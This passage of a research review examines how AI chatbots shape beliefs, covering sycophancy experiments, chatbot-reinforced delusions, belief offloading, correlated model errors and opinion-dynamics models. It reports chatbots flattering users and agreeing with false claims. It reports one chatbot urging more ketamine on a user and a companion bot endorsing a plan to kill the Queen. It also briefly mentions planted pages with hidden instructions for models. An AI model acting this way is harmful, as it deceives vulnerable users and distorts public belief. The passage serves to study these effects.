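Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much either kind of reply shifted people's views by itself. It is also unclear whether people in the third experiment were wrong to feel more in the right, since nobody had independently judged their conflicts. But the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which is a defect regardless of who was right.

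In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared decisions made after talking to a chatbot with decisions made without one. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with the chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, among participants who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to it made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the choices to move apart.

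Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, just as an employer who knows that all references are warm can still learn from the details in one. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic than users were used to, it made choices converge less, though it still did not make them diverge. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, which also fits this explanation.

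The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can flatter someone about an investment and still supply relevant facts, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. People may also have more to lose by admitting fault than by changing an investment.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a model about as sycophantic as commercial ones to a critical one. These results are compatible, since people may want roughly the amount of agreement they already get. People do notice very heavy flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that they rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies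 and found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

Flattery can also do harm by leaving mistakes uncorrected. In a problem-solving experiment, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot changed more of its users' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic chatbot did.

### Reports of AI-reinforced delusion

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues, who take the case from the *New York Times*, write that he took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Transcripts show that he came to suspect the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion kept worsening. By late 2025 the Human Line Project, which collects cases like his, had documented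 almost 300, and press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

These reports cannot establish how often chatbots cause delusions. People collected the cases because a chatbot was involved, and some of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would develop psychosis in any year even without using it. Someone who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more because they have stopped sleeping or fallen out with friends. Torres was also taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. But a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't start, and encouraging someone in that state to take more ketamine could plausibly do that. Comparing similar people who used more and less agreeable models would give better evidence.

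The case of Jaswant Singh Chail has a clearer record because it went to court. On Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a Replika companion chatbot, which told him he was "very well trained". Doctors found that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, notes that people often do not act on their delusions, and asks whether Sarai's approval helped Chail act on his. Osler calls this speculative, and nobody can know what Chail would have done without the chatbot.

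Osler uses such cases to argue that people can hallucinate "with" an AI system, rather than merely receive false statements from it. Osler's use of the word covers delusions and false memories as well as false perceptions. Sometimes the system introduces the error. Osler imagines Otto, a man with memory loss who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot adds a museum that does not exist, and he comes to "remember" it. In Chail's case the error was his own, and the chatbot supported it and helped him develop it.

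A chatbot can do this better than a notebook because it also seems like a companion. People who hear a strange noise ask whether someone else hears it too, and agreement makes the noise seem real. A chatbot can appear to provide that agreement even though it can't hear what is in the room. In Osler's example, a user says their mother is hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, and the chatbot accepts the story and suggests hiring a lawyer. More accurate models would not solve this problem, because no database records what is in the vault, but a model could at least ask how the user knows.

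### Handing over a belief

People with a firm grip on reality may still let a chatbot decide what they believe. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets three conditions for this. The belief must depend on the AI's output (uptake), the person must reason from the belief or act on it (formation), and the belief must keep guiding them later and in other situations (integration). For example, someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to their partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user starts an argument because of this, and keeps treating the partner as someone who does not respect them.

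The paper first requires all three conditions, then says the first two may be enough. Requiring only two covers far more conversations, including many whose effects would soon fade. The paper does not measure how often beliefs last long enough to meet the stricter requirement.

Someone who asks a chatbot to collect the arguments about a policy and then makes up their own mind has delegated only some research. The user who reached 0.98 confidence in their belief about their manager has offloaded the belief itself, because their confidence depends on the chatbot's repeated agreement.

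Offloading is "basic" when a belief comes directly from the AI, and "non-basic" when the belief rests on another belief the person has already offloaded. Suppose the resident who asked about the cycle lane now asks the chatbot which local news site to trust. Over the next year, the resident believes the recommended site's reports on ambulances, school budgets and council candidates. These beliefs all depend on the chatbot's recommendation, even though it may have said nothing about these subjects.

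If the recommendation was poor, correcting one report leaves the resident still believing the others. The reports may seem to confirm one another because they come from a site with a consistent outlook. Learning that the chatbot had no good grounds for its recommendation would undercut the resident's grounds for all of these beliefs at once, but the resident would have to remember which ones came from the site. Similarly, one good recommendation could improve a great many beliefs.

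### Fluency and warmth as evidence

The resident may have accepted the recommendation because it was clear, well organised and friendly. In people, such cues are some evidence of expertise. If four in five experts can explain a subject fluently but only one in five non-experts can, a fluent explanation has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of expertise. A language model is about equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong, so the fluency of a particular answer is little evidence that it is right, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

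*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) calls features such as fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they do not indicate what they would in a person. A person needs time and attention to be warm to someone, whereas a model can be warm to everyone with almost no effort. A chatbot also lacks the visible motive that puts people on guard against advertisers. Even people who know it is a machine may not be on guard, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that coherent language can still give them a strong impression of a mind.

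Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that still needs direct testing, and the existing evidence is mixed. It predicts that people will become better judges of a model when they get clear feedback about its errors, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. It also predicts that warnings will make people more vigilant, but warnings had no effect on people using biased writing assistants. Maynard also suggests that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice problems. However, frequent users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study seemed to handle sycophantic advice at least as well as others, which gives some reason to doubt this.

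### When deference is reasonable

A patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. Examiners have tested the doctor, colleagues may notice repeated mistakes, and a good doctor refers difficult cases to a specialist. The diagnosis should not depend on what the patient hopes to hear. The patient needs good grounds for thinking the doctor is reliable, which takes much less knowledge than checking the diagnosis.

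A model can earn trust in some of the same ways. Outsiders can test it on thousands of questions, and some models now rarely guess when they don't know the answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even the sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. But tests usually use neutral questions, and users often reveal their opinions. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. Newer models may agree with wrong answers less often, but developers would have to measure that separately from accuracy.

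If a model tends to agree with users, its agreement with a stated opinion is weaker evidence than a yes to a neutral question. Suppose a user has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, and the model answers neutral yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If the user asks without giving an opinion, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise the credence to 0.93. Now suppose the user says they believe the claim, and the model agrees with true opinions 95% of the time and false ones 64% of the time. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, which raises the credence to 0.69. Its disagreement would be much more informative, lowering the credence to 0.17, because the model seldom contradicts a user who is right.

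Users can therefore get more informative answers from a model by hiding their opinion, or by asking again in a new conversation as if they held the opposite one. If the answer changes to match the stated opinion, it deserves almost no weight. This works less well if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Asking the same model twice is also a poor substitute for a second opinion, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

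People have the least reason to defer to a model about quarrels like those Cheng and colleagues studied. A high score on factual questions is weak evidence that a model can judge a marriage or a friendship well, and the model has only one side's account. A mutual friend may be less patient and articulate, but knows both people.

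## How AI-shaped beliefs spread through a population

Someone who takes the word of a reliable model usually ends up better informed, but a population can end up worse informed if too many of its members rely on the same model. AI can also change the beliefs of people who never use it, because users repeat what chatbots tell them and AI text ends up on the web, where other people read it and later models are trained on it.

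### Many people, one adviser

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the cycle lane has slowed the ambulances. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, so one resident's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this. If voters are independent and each is right more often than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

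Now suppose that 21 residents stop judging for themselves and copy a model that is right 70% of the time. When the model is right, the majority almost always is too. When it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 residents must vote correctly to outvote it, which happens about 29% of the time:

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.29 \approx 0.79$$

| Residents who copy | Average accuracy of a resident | Majority right if they all copy one model | Majority right if each copies a separate, independent adviser |
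|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 21 | 62% | 79% | 99% |
| 41 | 64% | 70% | Over 99% |

Everyone who copies the model becomes more accurate, so no one has an obvious reason to stop. Taking advice does not harm the group if the advisers are as good as the model and make their mistakes independently.

In a large city, the damage would come suddenly once more than a sixth of voters copied the model. With fewer copying it, the remaining voters would outvote the model whenever it was wrong. But 60% of five-sixths is exactly half, so past that point the remaining voters who were right would no longer form a majority, and the city would be right only as often as the model.

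The example probably exaggerates how much AI would reduce a real town's accuracy. Residents who read the same newspaper already share mistakes, so their majority would be right less than 98% of the time even without AI. A more accurate model would also do less harm. With 41 copiers, the group is as accurate as the model, so a model that was right 99% of the time would slightly improve the result. A chatbot that agreed with what each resident already thought would leave the votes unchanged, although residents would cast them more confidently.

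### Whether a second model helps

People could recover some independence in their beliefs by using different models, but only if those models made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts cuts the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

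That correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads would have identical errors on every toss, though neither made a mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong answers available, models that picked among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The models matched substantially more often than that, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors. Some of this may be because certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone, but a user who switches between two good models still gets less independent answers than the models' different names suggest.

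Agreement between models should reassure people less than agreement between independent experts. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, at least two would disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases, even though the majority would almost never be wrong. If 20 chatbots with that accuracy hardly ever disagreed, they would probably be making the same mistakes.

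Shared mistakes affect public opinion only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but mostly because they were moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining movement towards the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

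The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. People who ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer may behave differently.

### What users pass on

Most residents may never ask a chatbot about the cycle lane but may hear about it from people who have. The DeGroot model is the simplest mathematical account of this process. In it, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of the opinions around them. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, also covers stubborn members, who influence others but never change their own minds. A chatbot that always gives the same answer can be modeled as a stubborn member.

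Suppose everyone gives a weight *a* to the chatbot's view, *m*, and the remaining weight to the people around them, including themselves. The town's average credence then changes each round as follows:

$$\bar{x}_{t+1} = (1-a)\,\bar{x}_t + a\,m$$

Each round multiplies the gap between the town's average and the chatbot's view by 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.05, the gap halves in about 14 rounds, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Suppose the town's average credence that the lane has slowed the ambulances starts at 0.30, and the chatbot's answer amounts to a credence of 0.80. After 14 rounds the average would be about 0.55, and it would keep rising towards 0.80.

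This assumes that residents have equal influence overall, so that talking among themselves doesn't shift the average. It also assumes that the weights and the chatbot's view stay fixed, and that nobody learns from other sources, for example by looking up the response times. Not everyone has to use the chatbot. If each resident hears a fair cross-section of the town, the average moves just as much when one resident in ten gives the chatbot half the weight as when everyone gives it a twentieth.

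The DeGroot model also assumes that people keep no attachment to what they first thought. The Friedkin–Johnsen model drops this assumption by giving a weight *b* to each person's starting view:

$$\bar{x}_{t+1} = (1-a-b)\,\bar{x}_t + a\,m + b\,\bar{x}_0$$

The average now stops after moving *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the way to the chatbot's view. If *b* is 0.20, that is one-fifth of the way, so the town's average settles at 0.40 instead of rising to 0.80.

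These weights are invented, but an earlier experiment gives a rough idea of *b*. When a chatbot secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, its effect faded by about 16% a week. If a round is a week, *b* is at most about 0.16, since friends who had not heard the arguments may have caused some of the fading. The value of *a* must vary greatly with the subject. Eight weeks of passing remarks about universal basic income barely changed anyone's opinion, while people who ask a chatbot about their health may give its answer a lot of weight.

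Simulations in which language models play the people show a similar contrast. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each model slightly distorted opinions when putting them into words; Llama, for example, shifted them all downwards. In groups that averaged what they heard, one-sided distortions built up into a confident consensus on the wrong value, while groups that stayed anchored to their starting views ended much closer to the correct one.

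Simulations in which a language model plays people may reveal more about the model than about people. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), groups of agents talked for 100 rounds, with half of each group starting in strong agreement with a statement and half in strong disagreement. When Llama played the agents, most groups moved from these extremes towards agreement. When Gemma played them, the groups stayed evenly split between the two extremes, regardless of who talked to whom.

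### True results and distrusted outsiders

People also choose what to repeat. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, debunking changed what people said they would post, while promotion hardly did, so people may pass on corrections in conversation more readily than falsehoods. But people often leave out where a claim came from. The resident who spoke at the council meeting never mentioned the chatbot, so nobody there could discount the claim for having come from one.

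A group can form false beliefs even if its members share only true results. In *The Misinformation Age* (2019), the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall describe a model in which scientists test which of two options is better. A propagandist passes on to policymakers only the real results that happen to favour the worse option. The policymakers can become confident that this option is better, even as the scientists settle on the right answer. The tobacco industry used similar methods to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

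Small studies make it easier for a campaign to mislead people by sharing only the results that suit it. Suppose scientists run 100 small studies, each with a 70% chance of pointing the right way. About 30 will point the wrong way, which gives the campaign plenty to share. If the scientists had pooled the same participants into five large studies, probably none would have pointed the wrong way.

A chatbot makes the 30 misleading studies easy to find and summarise, so they can spread without a propagandist. A resident who dislikes the cycle lane can ask for studies showing that such lanes delay ambulances, then post the list in good faith.

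Whether showing people the other 70 studies would help depends on why they had not seen them. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people have not heard the other side, from echo chambers, where people have learned to distrust it. Seeing the missing evidence can get people out of a bubble. But people in an echo chamber expect outsiders to produce such evidence, and may take it as proof that the warnings they heard about outsiders were right.

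In the averaging model, an echo chamber is a group whose members give no weight to outsiders' beliefs. Two such groups can each reach complete agreement internally without moving closer to each other.

A town that gets all its news from one chatbot is in a bubble. It becomes an echo chamber only if the chatbot or somebody else teaches people to distrust other sources. Chatbots have argued people out of conspiracy theories, which suggests that many believers are not in a sealed echo chamber, or at least have not learned to distrust chatbots. If the second explanation is right, this success may not last, because people discount a chatbot they consider politically biased.

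### How alike AI text makes people

AI text also influences people through the web, where it becomes material for new articles and for training new models. Wihbey (2024) points out in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that if AI has already shaped human values in this way, developers who want models to reflect those values are partly matching AI to itself.

Rare views are the most likely to disappear in this process. Suppose 2% of the pages a model is trained on express some view, and each page the model writes has a 2% chance of expressing it. The view then has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 pages of the model's writing, and if it doesn't appear, a later model trained only on those pages could not recover it. Real training data is far larger and includes human writing, so chance alone is unlikely to eliminate a view held by 2% of people. A greater threat is that models do not reproduce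 the proportions in their training data. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that training for helpfulness and safety pushes models towards uncontroversial answers.

Researchers disagree about how uniform AI outputs are. A 2025 paper argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind", in which each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers, even on open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) presents five lines of evidence against that paper's main example. It also finds that changing the prompt can make answers more varied, which weakens the earlier paper's case that only changes in training would help. But most users will not think to change the prompt.

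People's work can also become more alike in wording without becoming more alike in substance. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site. The code had become more similar in syntax, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants were solving problems in more similar ways. This result may not carry over to political argument, because contestants have a strong reason to look for an approach nobody else has tried, while someone writing to the council about a cycle lane does not.

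Science also rewards new ideas, yet *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which the range of topics studied narrowed with AI use, even as the scientists who used AI published more and received more citations. In the vote on the cycle lane, copying the model similarly made each copier more accurate but the town as a whole less accurate.

### How a small bias can grow

An AI system can amplify a bias as well as pass it on. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad and half were more happy, but people called 53% of them sad. An image-recognition program trained on their answers called 65% of new sets sad.

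New participants then judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer after each one, and could change their own. Over time, even their first answers became more biased. They called about 50% of the sets sad before seeing any of the program's answers, and 61% in the last block of trials. When the answers came from other people instead, participants' first answers did not become more biased.

The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them say "sad", nothing in the faces helps to predict them, so a program does best by guessing "sad" every time and being right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on labels like these, it called every set of faces sad. When they added the same small bias to accurate labels, the program's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Feedback may therefore be worst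 on subjects where people's judgements are least consistent.

Participants' trust in AI also affected their answers. When the researchers presented the program as another person, participants called only 55% of the sets sad by the end. In a separate task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate by about as much as a biased one made them more biased. People did not realise how strongly the biased algorithm had influenced them.

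The study followed the bias from people to a program and back to people, but it did not train a new program on the answers of the people the first program had influenced, so it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. Participants also had little to go on except a glimpse of some faces and the program's answer, whereas residents who hear that the lane delays ambulances can at least ask for evidence.

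### From feedback to lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what happens if the loop continues indefinitely. They define lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and persistent while its alternatives fade or vanish. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations, which vary greatly in how strongly they support the hypothesis.

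In the mathematical model, a number of people repeatedly measure some quantity. Their measurements contain random errors but are right on average. An AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result, and they treat its report as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of what they already believed. Suppose there are *N* members including the AI system, which gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, while each person gives the AI's report a weight λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a false value if:

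$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Otherwise it reaches the truth. The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each round trip between the people and the AI system. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements, including their random errors, end up outweighing everything people learn later.

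With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 in each direction are enough for lock-in, but the weights may shrink as the number of users grows. An AI system that gave each of a million users a millionth of the weight would not cross the threshold, even if all of them trusted it as much as themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking.

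One simulation used GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 agents and an apparent expert that secretly took its opinions from them. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the agents' opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about how people would behave, because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the expert and the same model played every part.

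The observational evidence comes from WildChat, a year-long collection of conversations with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The hypothesis predicts this if newer versions have learned from people whom older versions had influenced.

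The evidence was less clear for individuals. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after the updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues are not sure what caused the drops. A new version may have attracted people with different tasks. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe.

### Planted pages and agents that cite each other

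A chatbot that searches the web can repeat propaganda the day it is published, before any model has been trained on it. Marchal and colleagues warn that current models are still highly susceptible to misleading material planted in the sources they search, and to pages containing hidden instructions for the model.

Planted pages are likely to work best on subjects that few people have written about, such as ambulance times in a small town, and worst on widely covered ones, such as the result of a presidential election. If search software chose pages at random, 20 planted pages would make up 80% of the results on a question with five genuine pages, but only 0.4% on a question with 5,000. Good search engines favour trustworthy pages, but they can't do this when there are hardly any.

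AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could also create a false consensus by accident. Marchal and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse. It reports the story as news, and other agents repeat it. An agent with access to a trading account might then sell the company's shares and help make the story true.

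This is a prediction, but it involves the same mistake as counting the chatbot's two answers about the ambulances as separate evidence. To avoid it, a reader, human or AI, has to count original sources instead of articles, which is possible only if the articles cite their sources. Marchal and colleagues therefore want technical systems that record where information comes from.

### More alike or further apart

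Another prediction is that personalised AI will drive people's beliefs apart, causing fragmentation rather than homogenisation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think both could happen at once. People who rely on similar models may describe public issues in similar terms, while private conversations with a chatbot that remembers and agrees with them may make their individual opinions harder to change.

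*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses averaging models to study how AI affects writing, and distinguishes between one AI model that everyone shares and AI models personalised to each user. This distinction also matters for beliefs. In the averaging model of the town, a shared chatbot pulls everyone towards one view, whereas a chatbot that repeats each resident's starting view back to them acts like the weight *b*, which holds residents to their starting views.

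A flattering chatbot does only a little to keep people's views apart. If residents give it a weight of 0.05, otherwise hear a fair cross-section of the town, and have no other attachment to their starting views, only a twentieth of their original differences remains. Flattery could keep people far apart only if they relied on the chatbot much more than on one another, or stopped listening to anyone who disagreed. To drive them further apart than they began, the chatbot would have to offer each person a more extreme version of their own view.

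Some evidence counts against fragmentation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Similar fears about social media seem to have been exaggerated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research finding that people's online news sources are less divided by ideology than the people they meet face to face. They argue that chatbots may have a stronger effect than social media because a chatbot can answer a particular person's doubts and remember earlier conversations. But they accept that this would become a problem for society only if certain conditions hold, including that chatbots replace sources that used to expose people to disagreement.

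There is more evidence for homogenisation, though mostly in how people write. Several studies have found that AI assistance makes writing more uniform, but findings on ideas are mixed. There is even less evidence about beliefs, and similar writing doesn't show that people believe the same things, since they can use the same phrases to defend opposite conclusions. If beliefs are converging on a mistake, it may be hard to notice because usually only the user sees a chatbot's answers, whereas rivals can read and criticise what a newspaper prints.

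People's beliefs could also become more alike within groups and less alike between them. Models' answers in Chinese are more favourable to China's government than their answers in English, so people who ask in Chinese might come to agree more with one another and less with people who ask in English. A survey that measured only the average opinion in each country would miss this. Researchers would need to follow users of different models and languages for years, along with similar people who do not use AI, and measure how much beliefs vary within and between the groups.
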